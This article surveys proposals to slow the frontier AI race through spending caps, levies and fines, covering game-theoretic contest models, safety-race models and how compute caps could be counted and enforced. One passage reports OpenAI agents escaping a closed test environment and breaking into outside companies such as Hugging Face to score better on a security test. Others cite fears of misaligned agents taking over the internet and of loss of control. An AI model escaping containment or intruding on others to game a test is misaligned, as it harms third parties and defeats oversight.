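# Spending caps, levies and fines as ways to slow the race among AI developers

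## Why AI developers race, and where their money goes

Frontier developers train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability so far. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their largest expense is compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models, measured in operations or chip-hours. A lead in capability tends to last only months, so each company spends heavily to keep up, which gives the others a reason to spend more. During 2026, many people inside the industry came to argue that this competition moves too fast for safety work to keep pace. One way to slow it would be to target this spending.

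Proposals to limit AI developers' spending often use four terms. A spending cap is a fixed upper limit on what a developer may spend, in money or in compute, over a set period. An escalating levy is a charge whose rate rises as spending passes successive thresholds. A flat fine is a penalty that stays the same however far the firm exceeds the limit. A marginal penalty is the amount a firm pays for each additional unit of spending over the limit. Most current proposals would count compute rather than money. The two measures diverge over time because chips improve and the same dollars buy more computing each year.

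### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

In the summer of 2026, the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other player does, but when both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose developers A and B can each race or slow down, and A ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

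| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3 | 1 |
| **A races** | 4 | 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B slows, A takes the lead and the customers, and if B races, A avoids falling behind. B reasons in the same way, so both race and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

Decent evidence supports the right-hand column, where slowing alone is the worst result. The Russian magazine Profile, in *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, reports Anthropic chief executive Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's estimate that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files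 Its S-1*, interprets the company's share prospectus as a claim that it will lose to its rivals if it does not automate AI research. Developers also face pressure from freely available models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, finds that those small enough to run on a personal computer trail the frontier by less than a year, so a developer that stood still would soon have little to sell.

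The left-hand column is less certain. Developers say they would accept a slower pace if everyone did, but such statements are easy to make and don't show whether a firm would keep to the bargain once its rivals had slowed. If developers prefer a shared slowdown to winning (that is, if the 3 and the 4 trade places), they mainly lack trust, and reliable inspection might be enough. If the ranking in the table is right, inspection alone will not keep them to the bargain. Racing must also become less attractive, and a levy or a penalty could achieve that if it cost A more than A gains by breaking away.

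### Costs that fall on other people

So far the dilemma concerns only the developers, but the case for a public rule rests on what economists call an external cost, which is harm or risk that falls on people other than the firm that causes it. A firm that does not pay for a harm has too little reason to avoid it. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that the purpose of a tax on AI research would be to make developers bear risks that the market leaves out of the price.

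In a small example from July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI models that carry out tasks independently) had escaped a closed test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to score better on a security test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, so its staff bore much of the burden of OpenAI's experiment.

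The harms that worry researchers are much larger. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, groups them into three kinds. AI could help attackers in fields such as cyberwarfare and biology faster than defenders can respond. Developers could lose control of their models. A company whose internal models are far more capable than any the public can use could gain a dangerous amount of power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei also lists serious economic disruption, and he worries that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

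How much of this goes unpriced is debatable. Liability law already makes companies pay for some of the harm they cause through carelessness. Amodei wants to keep it that way, and thezvi quotes him with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But a court cannot collect more than a company owns, so liability doesn't fully cover the extreme cases. IFP concedes that existing evidence can hardly measure these risks and calls the danger of concentrated power speculative. AI research also has external benefits. New medicines would help many people who never pay an AI developer, and a rule that slows research would delay them along with the risks.

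### What the companies spend

"AI spending" can mean two quite different sums. The larger is capital expenditure, or spending on data centres, chips and power supply, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion a year worldwide. Most of it comes from the big technology companies that own the largest cloud data centres, often called hyperscalers. These companies have also signed leases and purchase contracts that do not yet appear on their balance sheets. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports that the ratings agency Moody's puts these commitments at $2.8 trillion for the five largest hyperscalers.

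The smaller sum is what frontier developers themselves pay for compute, much of it as rent to those same hyperscalers. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Adding the two sums would count some of the money twice, because hyperscalers build data centres and then recover the cost from their tenants. The trillion is also not a measure of spending on the race, since Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. A rule aimed at data centre construction would therefore affect many users who have no part in the race.

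According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft also rent it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Google is both a hyperscaler and a frontier developer, so its research spending is part of a much larger budget.

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, which it had to publish before selling shares, gives the best recent view of a single developer's accounts. The table follows the analysis in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The last two rows are the outlet's own estimates.

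| Anthropic, billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access for the public, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

The share that goes to training, research and internal use rose from about half to about two thirds in a year. Anthropic also says that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had. It could presumably have sold more of its capacity but chose to use it for research, which suggests that the company values the next model highly.

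Anthropic's future commitments are far larger than its current spending. Tom's Hardware totals the contracts named in the prospectus at roughly $800 billion, most of it due over the next ten years, while The Irish Times cites estimates closer to $1 trillion. Several of the biggest contracts require Anthropic to make a minimum payment whether or not it uses the chips. A cap on total spending could therefore conflict with payments the company has already agreed to make. Capping only the compute it uses for research would avoid this conflict, because the company could use the same chips for customers instead.

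### Experiments, training runs and inference

A developer uses compute in roughly three ways. Researchers run experiments, which include training small trial models and producing artificial training data. They then carry out a final training run, the long computation that produces the model the company releases. Inference is running a trained model, for customers or inside the company. R&D compute covers experiments, data generation and training, but not serving customers. Capabilities R&D is research and development that makes models more capable, as distinct from work on safety.

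According to the most widely used estimate, from Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and only about $500 million of that, or 10%, paid for the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments and other research. Many proposals would limit the size of a single training run. On these numbers, such a limit would directly affect only a tenth of the spending on R&D compute, and would not restrict the experiments from which developers learn how to get more capability out of the same chips.

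The evidence behind the 10% is thin. Epoch AI took OpenAI's total compute expenses from press reports, separately estimated the cost of training each model the company published or released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, and treated the rest of the research total as experiments. An error in either number would therefore change the result. Epoch AI calls its R&D figures for OpenAI "quite uncertain" because they rest on a news outlet's projections of the company's spending. The figures also cover only one company in one year. Epoch AI says the same pattern appears at other developers, and Anthropic's accounts are at least consistent with this, as they show much more spending on research than on serving customers.

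But those accounts do not separate experiments from final runs. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. Its research figure also includes internal use of its own model, Claude, which is inference by any technical definition. This internal inference will probably grow as models take over more of the research, and a rule that exempted inference would not cover it.

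AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes regulating how AI companies divide their compute. The government would require each company to devote some percentage to outside customers and another to safety research, and the company could use the rest for capabilities R&D. If the customers' share rose to 100%, the rule would amount to a pause.

### The pacing debate of 2026

Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. The idea predates the term. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on the largest training runs. Amodei writes that this made little sense at the time, because researchers could learn little about future dangers from models that weak. Attitudes changed in 2026. In April Anthropic revealed that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades,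 and on June 4 it called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face followed in July.

A week later, on July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. IFP calls "pacing" vague and suggests a narrower meaning. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks, and would give companies that passed a threshold incentives to move staff and compute towards safety work or customers.

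In his September essay, Amodei went further and said that companies must slow the pace of capability improvement. His two reasons were the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to build the next generation of AI models), which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, coordination among companies in democratic countries with government support, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

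The two governments that matter most, those of the US and China, rejected a proposed slowdown. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused because "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese response dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19. On November 30, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for a law. Three of them concern risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. The fourth is a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later frontier models, with an exemption for safety work (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). The fifth would let an agency block models that pass certain capability thresholds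 without matching progress in safety. In September, Amodei had suggested limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, he now prefers the thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

The waiting period limits time but not money or compute. A developer could spend any sum during those 60 to 90 days and keep using its older models for research. The same is true of the steps Anthropic took on its own: a 14-day version of the wait and a delay of at least six weeks in the first large training stage of its next model. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of that announcement. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors think about slowing down, though they evidently did not treat the delay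 as a disaster.

Many of the sharpest critics think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the waiting period but estimates that even the version proposed for the law would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He would rather cap R&D compute, and thinks it would be best to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, can hardly find words for how inadequate he finds the 14 days. Tech Trenches doubts that anyone outside Anthropic could confirm that the delay happened.

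Other opponents think any slowdown would do too much harm. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and that American companies and officials fear losing the lead to China. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, also has a stake. Parekh observes that a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, while capability thresholds would not. As of early December 2026, Amodei's principles remain a proposal. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill, but the president, who has already refused to slow down, would still need to sign it.

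## How spending drives a race: what the economic models show

A prisoner's dilemma ranks the outcomes of a race but does not give them monetary values. To calculate spending, economists use contest models, in which rivals pay to improve their chance of winning a single prize. These models can show how much firms would spend and how a limit would change that. Because the modeler chooses most of the inputs, the results are only as reliable as those choices and are not measurements of the AI industry.

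### A contest in which spending buys odds

In the standard model, which economists associate with Gordon Tullock's 1980 work on lobbying, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Each firm pays what it spends whether or not it wins. If the prize is worth V, one firm spends x, and all firms together spend X, that firm's expected profit is

V × (x/X) − x

The firm keeps spending as long as another dollar adds more than a dollar to its expected winnings. The extra dollar adds V(X − x)/X², so the firm stops where this equals 1. With n identical firms, X equals nx and the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Each firm therefore spends

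x = V(n − 1)/n²

This level is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no firm can gain by changing its own spending while the others keep theirs the same.

Suppose three frontier developers compete for a prize of $90 billion, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic and not as an estimate of what leadership in AI is worth. Each spends 90 × 2/9 = $20 billion. A one-in-three chance of winning is worth $30 billion, so each developer's expected profit is $10 billion. Together the three spend $60 billion, or two thirds of the prize, competing for it. If a fourth developer joined, each would spend less (about $16.9 billion), but the total would rise to $67.5 billion.

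Now suppose all three halve their spending to $10 billion. Each still accounts for a third of the total, so the odds don't change, and each developer's expected profit doubles to $20 billion. Any equal cut raises each developer's expected profit by the amount it saves. But each would profit even more by breaking the agreement.

| Spending, billions of dollars | Developer's chance of winning | Developer's expected profit |
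|---|---|---|
| It spends 22.4, both rivals spend 10 | 53% | 25.1 |
| All three spend 10 | 33% | 20 |
| All three spend 20 | 33% | 10 |
| It spends 10, both rivals spend 20 | 20% | 8 |

The payoffs rank as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, now with dollar amounts. A hard cap of $10 billion would hold the developers in the second row. Each would spend right up to the cap, because at that point another dollar of spending adds $2 to its expected winnings. A developer would also gain $2 from each dollar of spending it hid from the regulator. A levy or a fine would weaken this incentive by making each extra dollar of spending cost the developer more than a dollar.

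The model leaves out most of what the public cares about. It doesn't include safety, so it cannot show whether a developer that spends less also takes fewer risks. It also omits the people who would suffer from an accident and the customers who would benefit from better products. Spending in the model only decides who wins, so all of it is wasted for the firms as a group, whereas real research produces medicines and cheaper services and may enlarge the prize itself. The finding that equal cuts make everyone better off therefore applies only to the firms.

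### When a cap raises spending

The baseline also assumes identical firms. If the firms are unequal and the highest spender takes everything, a cap can increase total spending. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) shows this for two lobbyists who want the same political favour, such as a government contract. The politician awards it to whoever spends more, and the loser does not get their money back. Economists call this an all-pay auction, and Che and Gale consider it a suitable model of research contests too.

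Suppose the stronger bidder values the prize at 100 and the weaker one at 60. Without a cap, both vary their bids at random, because a rival who knew a bid in advance could bid slightly more. The stronger bidder can guarantee itself a profit of 40 by bidding 60, which the weaker one would never exceed, so the weaker one stays out 40% of the time. Expected total spending is 48, from Che and Gale's formula v₂(v₁ + v₂)/2v₁, where v₁ is the stronger bidder's value and v₂ is the weaker bidder's.

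Under a cap of 29, the stronger bidder can no longer outbid the weaker one, which can force a tie by bidding 29. A tie gives each an even chance of winning. That chance is worth 30 to the weaker bidder, so it always bids the full 29, and the stronger bidder has to do the same or lose.

| | No cap | Cap of 29 | Cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger bidder's expected spending | 30 | 29 | 20 |
| Weaker bidder's expected spending | 18 | 29 | 20 |
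| Expected total | 48 | 58 | 40 |
| Stronger bidder's chance of winning | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Stronger bidder's expected profit | 40 | 21 | 30 |
| Weaker bidder's expected profit | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The cap of 29 barely restrains the stronger bidder, but it makes the contest even, so the weaker bidder spends much more. With these values, any cap between 24 and 30 raises expected spending. A cap between 30 and 60 leaves it unchanged, and only a cap below 24 reduces it.

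The last two rows also bear on whether developers would support a cap. In the baseline, every firm gains from an equal limit, but here the stronger bidder loses from any cap between 10 and 30. A developer with a clear lead might therefore oppose a cap that its rivals would welcome.

More bidders can make the problem worse. Without a cap, only the two who value the prize most spend anything, so a third bidder who values it at 54 stays out and total spending remains 48. Under a cap of 17, a one-in-three chance of winning is worth 18 to that bidder, so it joins. All three then bid 17, for a total of 51. Che and Gale warn that limits on each firm's research spending could raise the total and bring the innovation sooner, which would defeat the purpose of a rule meant to slow AI.

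Later work found that this result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Kaplan and Wettstein (2005), in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment*, count the risk of punishment as part of the cost of a bid. As Che and Gale (2006) summarise the finding in a reply also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, a cap then has no effect unless it is rigid, meaning that the cost of bidding jumps at the limit. The same total outlay could still pay for less actual lobbying, because it includes the cost of punishment. *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006) adds a politician who already favours one side, and finds that tightening a binding cap then always lowers expected spending. The equivalent in AI might be customers who prefer one developer's products for reasons that a rival's money cannot quickly change. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that a lower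 cap may raise spending in a particular contest but always reduces the total that a government should expect beforehand.

The danger also disappears in Tullock's contest, where spending more improves a firm's odds but never guarantees a win. With the same values of 100 and 60, the two firms spend 37.5 in total. A cap of 20 restrains only the stronger firm, and although the weaker one spends slightly more in response, the total falls to about 34.6. The danger therefore depends on whether a small lead in AI wins everything. At present it does not seem to, because several developers sell competing models and their leads last months. If the first company to automate AI research pulled permanently ahead, the all-pay auction would describe the race better, and a regulator would have more reason to avoid a loose cap.

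### Trading safety for speed

The AI-specific models start with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. The enmity e measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

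In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it, where e is enmity. In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, with n teams competing, the risk of disaster rises by ε. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that number exceeds 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, giving a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, giving an 80% chance. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster drops to zero for two teams but only to 60% for five.

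The model leaves out spending and treats capability as pure luck, so it has no direct lesson for a cap on money, but it suggests an indirect one. The race is more dangerous when μ is small, because teams are then nearly equal in capability and a slight cut in safety can decide the winner. A spending cap that brought developers closer together in capability might therefore make the race more dangerous, even if it reduced total spending. But a cap that led some teams to merge or withdraw would usually help, since in most versions of the model fewer teams means less risk.

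### More money per firm can raise or lower the risk

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves its chance of arriving first, while spending more on safety delays its arrival but lowers the probability of "doom", an existential catastrophe.

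If the industry's total resources stay fixed but are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The industry then reaches AGI sooner, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. A cap on the whole industry's spending would not solve this problem, because it limits total spending but not the number of firms sharing it.

Giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on conditional doom risk (the chance of catastrophe given that AGI arrives) changes sign at a critical number of firms. A firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only below that number. Above it, the expected value is negative, yet firms race anyway. In a 2026 article from the Harris School of Public Policy, where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. According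 to the same article, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each has room to pay for safety as well as capability.

A limit on each firm's resources would therefore work as follows.

| | Few firms, below the critical number | Many firms, above it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value to a firm of achieving AGI | Positive | Negative |
| Arrival of AGI under the limit | Later | Later |
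| Risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives | Higher | Lower |

In the left-hand column, the limit gives people more time but makes the technology more dangerous when it arrives. Whether that is a good trade depends on what people do with the time, for example whether researchers outside the race use it to make AI safer. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, but that doesn't settle whether the industry belongs in this column. The critical number presumably depends on the size of the prize and the danger of a rushed system, and nobody can observe either one directly. Dziuda concludes that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources". She suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, which is nearly the reverse of a spending cap.

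Bueno de Mesquita also argues that developers who ask for regulation need not be public-spirited, since a common rule can relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety. The Tullock contest suggests they may also have a profit motive, because an equal cut in spending by all firms raises each one's profit.

### The price of compute

A regulator could also make compute more expensive instead of capping it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examined whether this would make developers safer. They object that earlier models treat capability as a gift of nature, when developers in fact buy much of it. In their model, each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance and safety:

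performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. "Safety" here means the odds against that developer causing a disaster. The exponents α and β measure how fast each output grows with compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. A high θ means a high "safety tax", which is what a developer gives up to build a safe system, not a government levy.

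For identical developers, a higher compute price makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles all its compute. Safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If θ is 2, safety falls by about 29%, because the extra safety work doesn't make up for the more capable system being harder to control, so a higher compute price reduces the risk. If θ is 0.5, doubling the compute raises safety by about 19%, and a higher price makes disaster more likely.

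It is unclear which case describes current AI. Jensen and colleagues cite one early experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, which gives some support to the case for cheaper compute. That evidence dates from 2022 and concerns chatbots much weaker than today's agents, so it deserves little weight. In the formulas, however, if safety compute is held constant, reducing the compute used for performance increases safety whenever θ is above zero. A levy or cap on capabilities R&D alone would therefore require a weaker assumption than one on all compute, provided that regulators could distinguish capabilities R&D from safety R&D.

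Jensen and colleagues also modelled charging developers different prices. A sufficiently large subsidy to one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to be careful. A small subsidy can do harm, and favouring a developer that is only slightly more cautious than the others often lowers safety. The mathematics was too complex for general proofs, so they tested their claims by computer on many sets of numbers. Developers in the model can't enter or leave the race, so it leaves out one of the likelier effects of a large price rise.

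### Restraint by one developer and rules for all

In all the models so far, firms make a single, permanent choice. Real developers watch each other and adjust, which changes some of the conclusions. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that keep choosing how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. If the disaster risk, the rate of safety progress and the firms' current earnings are all low, racing is the only equilibrium. If they are high, pacing is the only equilibrium, and in between either can happen. A limit that left developers with healthy profits might therefore help them to pace, because they would have more to lose in a disaster, while one that drained their profits might encourage racing.

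Armstrong and colleagues found the race safest when no team knew anyone's capability, but Fudenberg and Koh find pacing harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built. These findings conflict less than they seem to. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that Armstrong and colleagues' race is static, so no team can respond to what a rival does. A spending limit that developers must keep to over several years is closer to the repeated game, which favours disclosure.

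Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition may also lead firms to hold back so that they can learn from a rival's experiments. Developers in 2026 show little sign of doing this.

Gan (2026) makes the most detailed attempt to attach a timeline to a common limit, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The limit fixes the share of each developer's compute that goes to capability research, rather than the amount of money it spends. In his model, three developers pass through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, half their compute goes to capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgements.

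Developers in the model go too fast for two reasons. Each bears only a third of the danger it adds, which is an externality, and each wants to arrive before its rivals. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, on a scale where 1.39 corresponds to the 75% chance. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it removes 0.083 of hazard, whereas developers that maximised their joint payoff would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025. The contest for the prize accounts for 0.075 of the difference. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose to spend half their compute on research, so the 0.075 partly reflects that choice.

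| Gan's scenario | Share of compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One nearly stops, rivals respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | Differs by developer | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A developer that nearly stops on its own achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, finding that rivals should respond to convincing commitments by slowing down. In Gan's model, rivals respond to modest restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what a developer would own anyway, and by speeding up if it is smaller.

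Requiring more safety work without limiting speed still leaves the risk high. If every developer must devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, the risk falls from 75% to about 54%, but the developers put all their remaining compute into capability research. A common rule helps less if AI is less dangerous to begin with. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case.

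Even a rule that binds everyone must be strict to gain much time. In Gan's model, halving the research share from 50% to 25% of compute lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 to 22.1 months, and gaining a full year requires cutting the share to 7.7%. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute merely doubles the pace of progress, so halving it slows progress by less than half. He also assumes that each developer's stock of compute doubles every six months, so a developer under a fixed percentage limit soon has as much research compute as before.

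## What a spending cap would count and how it would be enforced

In the economic models, spending is a single number that everyone can see. A real regulator would have to choose which number to limit, and companies would then look for ways to keep that number low. A cap could count the total money a developer spends, the compute in a single training run, the compute it uses for all its R&D, or the share of its compute that goes to capabilities R&D. So far these are only proposals. The European Union's AI Act, which is law, uses training compute only to decide which models bring extra duties for their developers, and doesn't limit how much compute they may use.

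### Four things a cap could count

A cap on total spending would cover salaries, data and chips, and regulators could start from accounts that companies already keep. But it would count money spent serving customers the same as money spent developing the next model, so a company could comply by serving fewer customers without cutting its research.

A spending cap also becomes stricter or looser as the price of compute changes. If a developer may spend $10 billion a year on compute and prices fall by 30% a year, the same sum buys 2.9 times as much after three years. But some prices have recently risen. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* cites an estimate by the data firm SemiAnalysis that the hourly cost of renting Nvidia's H100 chip on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year. At the new price, $10 billion buys 37.5% fewer chip-hours, so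 a cap set in dollars would have become much stricter without the regulator intending it.

Counting compute directly avoids this problem. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that inspectors can measure compute and that only a few companies have enough of it to build frontier models.

The simplest compute cap would limit the number of operations in one training run. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI suggests that this would leave most R&D compute unrestricted. It would still slow some research because, as felipecalerof points out, certain methods only work on large models. For example, training models to reason step by step would have achieved little on a model as small as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

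A cap on all R&D compute would close this gap without restricting service to customers, but it would restrict safety research unless the rule exempted it. The last option, a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities R&D, would restrict neither. But somebody would have to decide which research improves capabilities, and the limit would grow whenever the company acquired more chips.

| A cap on | Covers | Misses | Effect of cheaper chips |
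|---|---|---|---|
| Total money | Everything the company pays for | Compute it receives at a discount | Loosens the cap |
| Compute in one training run | The final run of each model | Experiments and data generation | None, though more firms can afford to reach the cap |
| Yearly R&D compute | Experiments, data generation and training | Staff and human-written data | None, though more firms can afford to reach the cap |
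| Share of compute for capabilities R&D | The same, apart from safety research | Growth in the company's total compute | Loosens the cap if the company buys more chips |

Better algorithms loosen all four. The law firm Cravath (2026) notes that better data, new model designs and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) can produce a powerful model with fewer operations. If such improvements halved the compute needed for a given result each year, a model that initially needed eight times a fixed limit would fit within it after three years. A regulator would have to lower the cap regularly to keep it equally strict.

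### Failed runs, reused models, data and staff

Whatever the cap counts, the regulator needs rules about what to include. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles. They wrote them for laws that impose duties once a model's development passes a threshold, but most also suit a cap.

Casper and colleagues argue that developers should count all the resources they use, including those spent on failed runs and discarded versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends counting only end-to-end training and leaving out repeated computations and discarded branches. Casper and colleagues object that this would let developers omit a substantial part of their work. They give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That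 figure excluded the cost of R1, a more powerful model whose outputs DeepSeek used to train V3. If a cap allowed the same omission, a company could spend heavily on a "teacher" model and report only the cost of the cheaper "student" model trained on its outputs.

Models and datasets that other people release for free would not count toward the cap, because nobody can reliably find out what they cost to make and every rival can use them. But a developer could exploit this exemption by publishing a half-finished model, downloading it again and treating it as free. To prevent this, regulators may want to count anything the same developer released in roughly the six months before a project began.

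A developer could easily get around a single limit by changing where it gets its data. If only compute were limited, it would buy more text written by people, which is expensive but takes no compute. If only spending were limited, it would generate more text with a model, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with the rule applying once a developer reaches either one. Where a developer buys a service and cannot know how much compute it took, they would accept an estimate of the compute based on market prices.

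They leave out staff, general operations and hardware purchases. Leaving out staff is a large omission for a money cap. Hindustan Times reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back a single researcher, Noam Shazeer. If salaries didn't count, companies could use the money they saved on chips to bid for staff. That might not speed up research much, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Shazeer left for OpenAI less than two years later, shortly after telling one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute.

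Developers could also exclude work that only reduces risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. They would have to justify each exclusion in an itemised report that an auditor could check, since much safety work also makes models more useful. Casper and colleagues admit that grey areas would remain. One is basic research, which a developer may use in several models or in none. A cap on a whole company avoids this problem because it doesn't matter which model the research was for. But if the cap is yearly, a teacher model from last year doesn't count towards this year's total, even though the company still benefits from it.

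### A yearly cap with a backstop

felipecalerof would place two caps on each company. The main one would limit its total R&D compute in a given year, measured in operations, with failed runs included. Dollars or chip-hours would be easier to manipulate and would affect companies unevenly. A levy would apply to R&D compute somewhat below the cap, so that companies felt some pressure before they reached it.

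The second cap would limit each training run. Suppose the yearly cap is 10²⁸ operations and the cap on a single run is 10²⁷. Without the second cap, a company could stop its experiments and use the whole year's allowance to train one model, ten times the permitted size for a single run. Its research would slow down, but its next model might still be a big jump. The second cap prevents this while the yearly cap takes effect, which could take years because most experiments improve only later models. It also makes cheating harder, because one enormous training run is more difficult to disguise than thousands of small experiments.

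It is not always obvious which activities count as R&D. The proposal generally counts an activity if its results benefit the company's R&D in some way and the company either controls the compute or pays for access to someone else's model. Generating training data would normally count, but using a model to help with the company's finances probably would not.

A company could earn a higher yearly cap by getting approval for a safety case, which is a documented argument that it can manage faster progress. If approval raised the cap by half, the company in the example could use 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations. The extra research capacity would then make up for what the company spent on good safety research. Companies would also have a strong motive to lobby the officials who approve the cases. The AI Futures Project raises this concern about risk assessments in general, adding that a government could use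 them to punish a company it disliked. A plain compute limit is harder to abuse because it applies to every company equally.

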